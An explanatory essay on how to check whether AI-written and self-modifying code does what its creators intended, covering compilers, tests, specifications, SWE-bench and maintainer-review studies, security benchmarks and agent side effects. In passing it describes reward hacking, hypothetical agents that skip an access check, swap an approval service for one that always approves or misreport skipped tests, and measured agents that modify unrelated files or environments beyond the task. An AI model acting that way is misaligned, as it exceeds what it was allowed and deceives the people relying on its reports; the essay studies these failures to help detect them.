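# Checking AI-written and self-modifying code against what its creators intended

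## What it means for code to match its creators' intentions

A program matches its creators' intentions when it does what the people responsible for it want and nothing they don't want, including what they took for granted and never wrote down. Programmers have always had trouble achieving this, because a computer follows the text of a program, and the text may not express its writer's purpose correctly. The problem has grown since large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and code, began to write programs from a sentence or two of ordinary language. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap, and argues that AI widens it in two ways: AI produces code faster than people can read it, and the code looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests, so its mistakes are harder to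 spot than those in hand-written code.

AI writes most of the new code at Google and Anthropic, by the companies' own figures. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April 2026, with engineers approving it, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to the company's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*. At Anthropic, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the lines that went into the production codebase in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing put Claude's share at more than 90% of "contributions" in September 2026, as Business Standard reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. But Anthropic did not define a contribution in the filing, and it conceded that no third party had verified several of its operating metrics, as Infobae noted in *Claude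 escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), so the rise from 80% to 90% may partly reflect a different way of counting.

Percentages like these measure volume. Pichai himself has since called the share of AI-written code a poor measure, as Mint reported in *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question*, and pointed instead to rollbacks, the changes that engineers later have to reverse. They fell by about a third in the four weeks after Google introduced a new coding agent. That is closer to the point, though a rollback only records a failure that somebody noticed. Finding out whether code does what its creators wanted takes five questions, each harder than the one before:

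1. Does the code compile?
2. Does it pass its tests?
3. Does it meet its specification, the written statement of what it must do?
4. Does the specification state the intent?
5. Does the intent survive when the system rewrites itself?

A computer can check in seconds whether code compiles, and nearly as fast whether it passes existing tests. Showing that the code meets a specification on every input may take a mathematical proof. Only people can settle whether the specification states what the creators intended, and that question comes up again each time a system rewrites itself.

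### What a compiler establishes

A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into instructions that a machine can run. Before translating, it checks the code's grammar, including whether brackets close and whether each statement has a form that the language permits. It also checks names, so that code cannot call a function that doesn't exist. In languages such as Java and Rust, it also checks types, the kinds of value that each part of the program handles (such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list of whole numbers), and rejects an attempt to divide a piece of text by a whole number. Python, the language of the example below, checks less in advance. It checks grammar before the program starts, but it usually detects a misspelt name only when the running program reaches that line.

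Compiler checks are useful because a type error caught at compile time never reaches a user. But each check compares the code with the rules of the language or with other parts of the code, and neither contains the program's purpose. A function named `remove_duplicates` could return an empty list every time and still compile. If a programmer renamed it `add_duplicates` throughout, the compiled program would behave the same way. In some languages, programmers can write much of a specification into the types, so compiling the program comes close to proving that it meets the specification, but somebody still has to write the specification.

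### One request, two programs

Lahiri's example is a request that any programmer might make: given a list of integers, remove duplicates. Take the list [1,2,3,2,4]. A typical language model, Lahiri reports, answers with this:

```
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

The function uses the numbers as keys in a dictionary, which can hold each key only once. It adds 1, 2 and 3, adds nothing for the second 2 because that key already exists, then adds 4 and turns the keys back into a list, [1,2,3,4]. We will call this the keep-one program.

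The same words can also mean that any number with a duplicate should go altogether:

```
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return [n for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1]
```

This function, called the drop-all program here, counts how often each number occurs and keeps only those that occur once. The number 2 occurs twice, so the function removes both copies and returns [1,3,4].

Both programs compile and run, and both take a list of whole numbers and return a list of whole numbers, so a strict type checker would accept either. Someone cleaning up a mailing list wants keep-one, so that each person gets one letter, while someone searching a list of purchases for customers who bought only once wants drop-all. A human colleague would know which from the context, or would ask. In Lahiri's account, a language model chooses by statistical patterns in its training data, with no grounding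 in what this particular user meant. That claim is too strong for a coding agent that can read the rest of the project, where the surrounding code often makes the meaning plain, but the one-line request alone doesn't show which program the user wants.

Testing is of limited help because a test only compares a program's output with what the tester expects. Both programs return [1,3,4] unchanged, so both pass a test on that input. Only a list with a repeated number can distinguish them, and to write down the expected output for one, the tester must already have decided what "remove duplicates" means. If the tester has the same misunderstanding as whoever wrote the code, the wrong program passes.

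A specification can do better. For the drop-all reading, Lahiri writes a postcondition, a checkable statement that must hold of the function's result. It requires that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the input appears in the result. This removes the ambiguity, since the keep-one program fails because its result contains a 2, which occurs twice in the input. But a program that returned [4,3,1,1] would meet both conditions despite scrambling the order and adding a duplicate, because 4, 3 and 1 each occur once in the input and none of them is missing from the result. Lahiri wrote the conditions to tell two readings apart, which they do, but they don't cover everything a user would want.

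### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that code meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification describes what people want. Showing that the drop-all program satisfies Lahiri's two conditions is verification; noticing that the conditions allow [4,3,1,1] is validation. If verification fails, somebody usually has to repair the code, whereas if validation fails, somebody has to repair the specification and recheck every program that passed the old one.

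Lahiri describes three ways to verify that code meets a specification. Testing tries a finite number of inputs. Runtime checks evaluate the specification each time the program runs, which slows it somewhat, and catch a violation only when it happens. A proof covers all possible inputs. Lahiri also counts a test as a small specification, since it gives the expected output for one input, and on that view passing tests is the weakest way of meeting a specification. It still makes sense to consider tests separately, because five tests constrain the program on five inputs, while a postcondition applies to every input the function may receive.

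Validation has no comparable tools because, Lahiri argues, only the user can judge whether a specification is correct, since the intent exists only in the user's head. Software can find a surprising case and prompt the user for a yes or a no, but a person has to answer. People also work out what they want partly by seeing what they get. Someone who asks for duplicates to be removed from a list of numbers may not think about order until the numbers come back scrambled, in which case their intention was incomplete when they made the request.

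### Ordinary software, code for AI, and code that rewrites itself

How much a mismatch matters depends on what the code is for. Most of the code that AI writes is ordinary software. Anthropic's example of a beginner's task is an export button that does not work; a larger one comes from April 2026, when Claude made over 800 fixes that cut a class of errors in the company's programming interface by a factor of one thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years. The intention in such work is fairly plain, and many failures show up in the product, where users complain. Even so, an error count can fall because the errors have stopped or because the code has stopped reporting them, and somebody has to look to know which. (Nothing suggests that the second happened at Anthropic.)

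AI also writes code that trains or tests AI. According to Business Standard, Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to run experiments, to generate and process training data, and to automate evaluations and safety audits. Mistakes in this code can do harm indirectly. For example, developers routinely strip repeated passages from training data. If a safety warning is widely quoted, a keep-one program leaves a single copy of it, while a drop-all program deletes every copy. The drop-all program would run without errors. The effect would appear later, as a gap in what the new model knows, and few people would think to look for the cause in a two-line function. A mistake in code that tests AI corrupts the evidence people use to judge the model.

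Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real-world training speedups. The value of a speedup also depends on how thorough the correctness checks are, because the model is free to change any behaviour they do not cover. A system may even score well without doing what the testers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

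The hardest case is a self-modifying system, an AI system that can change its own code, instructions, memory or trained parameters. Suppose an assistant keeps its standing instructions in a file and tidies the file with `remove_duplicates`. Two managers have each added the line "ask before deleting customer records". If the function keeps one copy of a repeated line, the rule stays. If the assistant rewrites the function so that it deletes every copy, the rule disappears the next time the file is tidied, and every later version of the assistant works without it. The assistant can lose the rule this way without being told to drop it and without any bad motive.

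Anthropic uses the term recursive self-improvement for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The company wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point. At present, each version of Claude helps to build the next, while engineers direct and review the work. In its later filing, Anthropic added that it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible, as Infobae reported in *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). It also worries that the rare misalignment in today's models, behaviour that departs from what their developers wanted, could compound as models build their successors, though it has not observed this.

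### Whose intentions, and for how long

The "creators" of a piece of software include the user who makes the request, the developer who maintains the software, and the company that answers for it, which may or may not be the company that trained the AI. Their wishes can conflict. For example, a user might ask an AI agent to speed up a slow export button, and the agent might do so by skipping the check on who may see the records. The user gets a faster button, but the developer loses a check they put there, and the company may have a data breach. Lahiri observes that most programming changes existing code, and that the intent behind a change therefore includes the existing code, tests and specifications as well as the request. The relevant intentions can thus include those of people who left the company years ago.

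A company may also have more than one intention. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the company's duties as a public benefit corporation. Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An engineer cannot test code against such a balance. Before anyone can check code against "the creators' intent", someone with authority has to decide whose intent counts and whose takes priority in a conflict.

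Intentions also differ in how long they last. A request for an export button is fulfilled once the button works, and a person can check that by clicking it. A lasting value, such as keeping customer records private, reporting failed tests honestly or accepting correction, applies to every task, including those nobody has thought of yet. One good result is weak evidence that a system holds to such a value, because most tasks give the system no occasion to violate it. Programmers can turn some lasting values into specifications that they can test and perhaps prove the code meets, such as "No function returns a record to a person without permission to see it." Honesty about one's own work is much harder to specify.

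For a self-modifying system, the lasting values matter most. Value preservation means that a successor, the version that results from a self-modification, still pursues and respects what the creators wanted of the original. The successor need not behave identically, since people usually let a system modify itself to change some of its behavior. The assistant in the example above may rewrite its tidying function any number of times, provided that the line about customer records remains in the file and the new version still acts on it.

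## How much compiling and passing tests really show

A compiler checks only that code follows the rules of the language, so most everyday evidence that code does what its creators wanted comes from tests. But tests can pass wrong code (a false pass) or fail correct code (a false failure). Researchers have found many cases of both, even where nobody was trying to game the tests.

### What a clean run of tests supports

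Suppose a programmer runs a new version of `remove_duplicates` on 60 lists and it handles them all correctly. It may still fail on other lists, and a short calculation gives an upper bound on how often.

Let p be the failure rate, the share of real uses in which the function returns the wrong result. If the programmer picks each test at random from real uses, a single test passes with probability 1 − p, and n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A function that fails 5% of the time would pass all 60 of 60 tests with probability 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, and one that fails more often would be even less likely to pass them all. Because these probabilities are below 5%, statisticians rule out failure rates of 5% or more "with 95% confidence" after 60 passes. The highest rate they can't rule out makes (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05, so it is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact bound in *Practical Boundary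 Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/n once n passes about 30, an approximation called the rule of three.

After sixty passes in a row, the failure rate could still be nearly 5%, which is nearly 5,000 wrong results in 100,000 uses. Three hundred passes lower this upper limit to 1%, and supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 takes about 300,000. The function may well be perfect, but no number of passes can prove it.

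The drop-all program from earlier deletes every copy of a repeated number. If its users wanted one copy kept, and one real list in fifty contains a repeat, the program is wrong 2% of the time and passes 60 randomly chosen tests with probability 0.98^60, about 30%. A tester who thought briefly about the function's purpose would try a list with a repeat and catch the mistake. Tests chosen this way can work much better than random ones, but the rule of three no longer gives a failure rate for them.

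The rule assumes that the tests resemble real use and that nobody fitted the code to the tests. The first assumption often fails because programmers write tests for the cases they think of, which are usually the ones they remembered to handle in the code. Sixty tests of nearly the same input also provide little more evidence than one.

Passing tests are much weaker evidence when the code was edited until it passed, because the editing would have continued until then whatever the failure rate on other inputs. This happens in ordinary work, without any bad faith. A programmer runs the tests, sees three failures, edits the code and runs them again until everything passes. Coding agents work the same way.

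### Wrong code that passes

Much of the evidence on false passes comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that was long the standard measure of coding agents. Each problem starts from an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of edits. An automated grader then runs tests that failed before the original fix and should now pass, along with tests that already passed and should still pass. The AI never sees these tests, so it can't keep editing its patch until they pass, which makes the benchmark fairer in this respect than most everyday testing.

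About one passing patch in five may be wrong. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard, and 2,184 of the patches (19.78%) failed. To build the stronger tests, they first had a language model write tests for lines of code that the fix affected but the existing tests never ran. Then they had a model write subtly wrong versions of each fix that still passed, and added tests to catch those.

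One task in Django, a toolkit for building websites, was to hand a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. Twenty-five patches left out the step that converts the password to text. They all passed the original test because its password, "secret", is already text, but they fail if the password is stored as a number. Even a thousand more tests with passwords made of letters would have missed the mistake. Django's maintainers, who decide which changes enter the project, included the conversion in their own fix, so they presumably wanted it.

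The figure of one in five depends partly on language models, which wrote the new tests and voted in groups of three on whether a variant of a fix was wrong. Some of the 2,184 patches may be correct code that the new tests wrongly reject. Yu and his co-workers tried to prevent this by loosening any test that rejected an equivalent fix.

Even when the tests are hidden, a model may produce code fitted to them, because the 12 projects are public and companies train models on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company's staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model identified the parameter as one from a later version of Django. When OpenAI probed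 GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all three reproduced original fixes or the exact wording of some problems. A pass on such a problem may show only that the model was trained on the answer.

### What maintainers would accept

Better tests still leave out anything that nobody thought to test. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, instead asked four software maintainers whether they would merge AI-written code into their projects. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, which runs tests. All three projects are in SWE-bench Verified, and the maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 of its 500 issues. The code came from five models, including GPT-5, of which the oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet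 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a human or an AI had written each pull request.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR rescaled the scores so that 68% acceptance counted as 100%, which means a model with 34% of its pull requests accepted would score 50%. On that scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, roughly half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests would not have been merged.

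Maintainers rejected a third of the human-written code that their own projects had accepted, which raises a fair question about what a rejection means. Many of these rejections seem to reflect disagreement about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human pull requests as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR therefore reran the analysis, counting any AI pull request rated more than 80% of the way there as a success. The scores were still only about half the grader's, so disagreement over details can't account for most of the gap.

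The reasons for rejection matter more for judging intent. METR sorted them into code that failed to fix the issue or had bugs, code that broke something else in the project, and code of poor quality, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Code in the first two groups is a false pass in the strict sense. But poor-quality code may do exactly what the maintainers want and yet be code they don't want to look after, so METR's gap can't be used as an error rate for the programs' behaviour. METR still attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

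The mix of failures also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found that more of its patches passed the tests without doing the job. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests passed them and were rejected only for code quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

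METR cautions that each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after review. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. Maintainers reviewed the code without being able to run their projects' usual automated checks, which may have made them warier, but METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

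The study provides little evidence on whether the gap is growing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's, a difference significant only at the 10% level. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The newest model in the study dates from autumn 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with models released in 2026. A commenter on the post *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that code quality had jumped noticeably with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which METR did not test. Many people share that impression, but it comes from using the models, not from a study. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, said that even a tenfold shortfall may not last long, since AI capabilities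 are doubling every three to six months.

The closest thing to a follow-up is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks from their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each, and listed what they would require before merging a solution. A solution that misses any requirement classed as a blocker scores zero. In June 2026 the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

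Code can behave correctly and still miss what a maintainer wants. In one task, the maintainer asked for a single function that prints every warning in the program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there, and the rest will still go to the error output. A test that compares the printed output can't detect this flaw, which the maintainer had made a blocker for accepting the code.

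FrontierCode's scores can't be compared directly with METR's. The maintainers chose difficult tasks, and a score is a weighted mark, so 51.8% doesn't mean that they would merge 51.8% of the solutions. Cognition also sells coding agents and has an interest in which benchmarks people use. It has since moved its public leaderboard to version 2.0, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes, so the June figures are already out of date. They still suggest that the shortfall METR found did not disappear with the next models.

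### Correct code that fails

METR assumed that maintainers would also have rejected every patch the automated grader failed. It checked this with 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found one issue where the grader had rejected valid code. The true rate could be higher than one in 27, because METR did not pick the patches at random, and even in a random sample of that size, one case would be compatible with a true rate of about 16%.

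OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type information in its diagrams. The tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue didn't mention, so any solution that named its function differently failed before the tests checked its behaviour. In another 18.8%, the tests checked things the description didn't request. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy described a single bug, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three, and models often fixed the one described and failed on the other two.

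The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found hard, where bad tests would be concentrated. It still comes to 82 problems, or 16% of all 500, without counting any flawed problems that OpenAI didn't audit. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% of problems were flawed, partly because the project's maintainers had merged every one of the original fixes. Merging shows that the original fix was acceptable, but not that the tests would pass a different good fix. OpenAI gains something from the finding, since flawed tests help to excuse its models' failures, but the pylint and SymPy cases are public and anyone can check them.

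OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after auditing Pro as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of those broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Some tests were too strict, and some instructions were misleading or left out requirements. Other tests checked too little, so half-finished fixes could pass. The engineers chose inadequate checking as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

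The best models' pass rate on these tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80% of all tasks, then it passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may reflect good guesses about what the tests required, and others may be incomplete work that the tests missed.

Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated both kinds of error. It took 30 tasks each from DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat reported that the SWE-bench Pro graders accepted wrong code 8.5% of the time and rejected correct code 24% of the time. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, puts the total at 32.4% of runs, so the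 two rates appear to be shares of all runs. Datacurve was evaluating a competitor and relied on an AI judge, but its figures, like OpenAI's audit, suggest that the problem is large.

False failures may do more harm in training than in measurement, because a model learns from which of its attempts pass. SWE-Gym is a collection of similar tasks for training coding agents. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes how two AI systems, one built on Claude and one on GPT, checked 2,265 of these tasks for tests that were too strict. A system could count a task as flawed only if it wrote an alternative fix and ran the tests to show that they rejected it. This happened in 1,091 tasks, nearly half, and both systems confirmed 963 of them. The judgment that an alternative fix was reasonable was still an AI model's opinion. The remedy was to add the unstated requirement that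 the tests enforced to the task description without giving away the solution, which worked in 184 of 588 attempts.

### Why people go on using tests

Tests are still worth using. Once somebody has written a suite, it takes little effort to run, gives nearly the same result every time, and can be rerun after every change to the code. Maintainers have little time, and their verdicts are less consistent. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) defends test-based scoring as easy to reproduce and to compare across models, and calls correct behaviour a necessary but insufficient first step. METR likewise does not claim that people should stop using benchmarks to compare models.

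Test errors that would ruin an absolute score can leave a comparison between models intact. If a tenth of the tests are impossible for every model, each loses about the same number of points and the ranking stays the same. The ranking becomes unreliable when errors affect models unequally, as when one model has seen more of the answers in training. Under Yu and colleagues' stronger tests, the leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place. But the original top five were within 2.4 points of one another, so some reshuffling was to be expected. A two-point lead on such a benchmark therefore means very little, though a thirty-point lead probably reflects a real difference.

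Comparisons between models can also mislead, because the tests measure only part of what people want. METR used its data to estimate each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 39 minutes according to the automated grader, second of the five models, but only 2 minutes according to the maintainers' decisions, level with the oldest model in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on both measures, with 50 minutes by the grader and 8 by the maintainers. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most of the tasks are of similar length.

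Tests can also be much better than the ones in these audits. DeepSWE has 113 tasks written from scratch, and according to Epoch AI, each is graded by a hand-written program that checks what the code visibly does, not how it is implemented. In Datacurve's own comparison, those graders accepted wrong code 0.3% of the time and rejected correct code 1.1% of the time. SWE-bench's tests came from pull requests, where they were used to check one fix that a maintainer was already looking at, whereas writing DeepSWE's graders required deciding in advance which behaviour any acceptable solution must show.

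## What to check for beyond correct output

Giving the right output is only part of what good code must do. Suppose a shop asks an AI agent for a refund function and has a rule that refunds above $500 need a manager's approval. The example comes from Republic World's *AI-Generated Code Has a Testing Problem. Here's How to Address It*. A faulty version might look like this:

```
def refund(order, amount, requested_by, approved_by=None):
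    if amount > order.total_paid:
        raise ValueError("refund is larger than the payment")
    payments.send(order.customer, amount)
    log.record(order, amount, requested_by, approved_by)
```

A programmer tries three ordinary tests. A clerk refunds $20, and the customer receives $20. A clerk tries to refund more than the customer paid, and the function refuses. A clerk refunds $600 with a manager's approval, and the customer receives $600. All three pass, and the third even looks like a test of the approval rule. But it would pass whether or not the code enforced the rule, because it only tries a refund that the rule allows. The function records the approver's name without checking it. These lines are missing from the top:

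```
    if amount > 500 and not is_manager(approved_by):
        raise PermissionError("refunds above $500 need a manager's approval")
```

The fault shows up in a test that requests $600 without approval and checks that the function refuses and sends no money. Republic World suggests finding out whether a test suite covers the rule by removing the approval check and seeing whether any test fails, and none of the three tests here would fail.

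### Nine properties

The shop has other requirements for its refund code besides the approval rule, and many of them don't show in the output either. The table lists nine properties, each with a failure that could happen in the shop.

| Property | What it means | A failure | A check that finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested behaviour in combination | Each feature works, alone and with the others | A refund on a discounted order pays back the full price | Tests that combine features, amounts and users |
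| Existing behaviour | Whatever the change was not meant to alter works as before | Adding refunds changes how the shop rounds tax on sales | Rerun old tests; compare old and new versions on the same inputs |
| Side effects | The code and the agent touch only the files, data and networks that the task needs | A test run emails real customers | Run in an isolated copy; compare files, data and network traffic before and after |
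| Permissions | The code and the agent have no more access than the task needs | The refund service can send money to any bank account | List what each account may do; try actions that should fail |
| Security | A hostile user can't get anything they aren't entitled to | A clerk edits the request to claim the role of manager | Attack the running program |
| Behaviour on failure | When something breaks, the code stops safely and reports it | The payment service is slow to answer, the code retries, and the customer gets two refunds | Break connections on purpose |
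| Safeguards, logs and tests | The change leaves existing checks and records working | The agent swaps the approval service for a stand-in that always approves | Inspect changes to tests and logs; remove a safeguard and see whether a test fails |
| Readable code | Another person can understand and change it | The $500 limit appears in six files | Ask somebody else to change the limit |
| Accurate report | The agent's account matches what it did | The agent reports that all tests pass but skipped two | Compare the report with the change; rerun the tests |

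Several of these would expose the missing approval. Tests that combine amounts with users would include a clerk requesting $600 without a manager. A security tester would try the same thing because a dishonest clerk would. If an earlier version enforced the rule, replaying the requests it refused would show that the new version accepts them. If the agent reported adding manager approval, a reviewer comparing the report with the code would find no such check. Narrow permissions would not expose the fault but could limit the damage, for example if the payment provider refused large transfers without a manager's signature.

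Whoever writes the specification has to ask the shop what the rule means, because none of these checks can show that. For example, two refunds of $300 on one order might or might not need approval.

### Code that works but is not secure

Researchers have scored security separately from function more often than any other property on the list. In each of the 392 tasks in *BaxBench* (2025), a model writes a backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. The benchmark tests whether the program works, then runs attacks written by security experts against it. The attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. The models it tested are now old, but newer benchmarks have found the same problem.

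Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from security flaws that human programmers had introduced and later repaired. They took the version of a project from before the repair, deleted the flawed feature, and asked an agent to write it again from a description that did not mention the flaw. Older tests check that the feature works, and tests that came with the repair check that it is secure. Claude 4 Sonnet running in SWE-agent, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands, did best on the functional tests. It passed them on 57.0% of the 186 tasks but passed both sets on only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure.

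In one task, an agent wrote Django's password-checking function. The secure version does some dummy work when an account has no usable password, so that login attempts take about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately in that case. It gave the right answer, but an attacker could use the timing difference to work out which usernames exist.

Security scores have since risen, but they remain far below functional ones. Endor Labs, a company that sells software security tools, runs newer agents on the SusVibes tasks. In April 2026, according to Endor Labs' *Agent Security League*, the agent with the best functional score, 84.4%, scored 7.8% on security, and no agent exceeded 17.3% on security. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.2% on function and 37.4% on security, according to Compagna (2026), *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*. Endor Labs discounts solutions that it believes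 a model copied or remembered, and leaves out tasks with unreasonably strict security tests, so its figures aren't fully comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, found a similar gap across seven programming languages. They turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks, each asking for a function, a whole file or a larger part of a project. The instructions describe only what the code should do. Six recent models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, passed both the functional and security tests on only 25.1%. In one task, Kimi K3 wrote a feature for importing files and tested it with 33 checks of its own. The feature passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because anyone who uploaded a file could choose which types of object the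 program created from it.

The models did best where security is part of careful programming, and worst where it depends on a policy nobody had stated. Across the six models combined, 34.3% of attempts passed both sets of tests when the risk was a memory error, such as writing past the end of a list. The figure was 18.3% for access control (who may do what) and 0.7% for tasks where the code had to withhold sensitive information. The refund rule is also this kind of policy, because an agent that hasn't been told about the $500 limit can't infer it from good programming practice.

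A general reminder to write secure code helps, within limits. When Wu and colleagues added a one-sentence reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol's security score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and its function score fell by only 1.5 points. Of the other three models they retested, two improved by at least 15 points and the third by about one. But the reminder hardly helped with withholding information. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes a more specific remedy, in which a second process attacks each patch and returns any successful attack to the agent for repair. This raised security scores in every combination tested and largely preserved function.

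All these scores require a program to pass both sets of tests. This matters because a program that does nothing resists every attack. *SoK: AI Secure Code Generation* (2026), a review of the field, describes a technique that produced the highest share of secure programs among those that worked, but often by breaking programs that had worked before.

The figures show that a functional score gives little idea of the security score, but they don't show that AI writes less secure code than people do. SusVibes and the Last Secure Code Benchmark test agents on places where the original code was vulnerable, so the original code would fail every security test. The benchmarks measure how often agents avoid known vulnerabilities, and agents presumably fail less often on ordinary code.

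Following a project's conventions, which maintainers want, can also conflict with security, because existing code may contain flaws. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects, each in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol produced working code that resisted a known attack in 91.0% of runs when the similar code was secure and 42.0% when it was insecure. Across five models, the average drop was 35.4 percentage points, and an instruction to follow the project's style widened it. When later asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Agents therefore often introduce flaws they are able to recognize, and a separate security review by the same model can find them.

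### What else the agent changed

Tests and benchmarks that check only the finished program also miss what an agent does along the way. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can complete its task and still cause damage through steps the user never authorised. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) looked for such steps. On file-management tasks, agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases. On system tasks, they altered the working environment in up to 53% of cases, for example by installing software, and left behind scripts nobody had requested in up to 79%.

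A leftover script is usually harmless, so these rates are a poor measure of harm. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) has a more useful test. One of its criteria is whether a careful and competent agent could have finished the job without the side effect. For example, a task may require making a script executable, but it rarely requires letting every user of the machine rewrite it.

To detect side effects, a checker has to record everything the agent could have affected, since a log of file changes won't show data sent over the network. It also helps to leave some limits unstated, because an agent that has just read a list of forbidden folders may avoid them without having a general sense of what the user would mind.

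Changes to existing behaviour, called regressions when they break something, are easier to find because the project already has tests. METR's maintainers rejected some patches because they caused regressions. A newer model can complete more tasks and still cause more regressions. According to *TensorBench* (2026), OpenAI's Codex 5.4 completed more tasks than Codex 5.3, but 36.7% of its patches broke at least one existing test, up from 28.1%. The rate fell to 23.6% with Codex 5.5.

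### When agents build on their own code

Most of these benchmarks set one task at a time. Developers more often ask for a feature, then an extension, then an upgrade, each built on what the agent wrote before. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026) tests this with 69 chains of 5 to 15 steps. In one chain, the agent writes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for version 5.1 of the language Lua, and then updates it for each later version up to 5.5. The agent starts each step from the files it left after the previous one and has two to four hours to finish. Hidden tests then check the new work and, in most chains, the earlier behaviour too. An agent solves a chain only if it passes every step.

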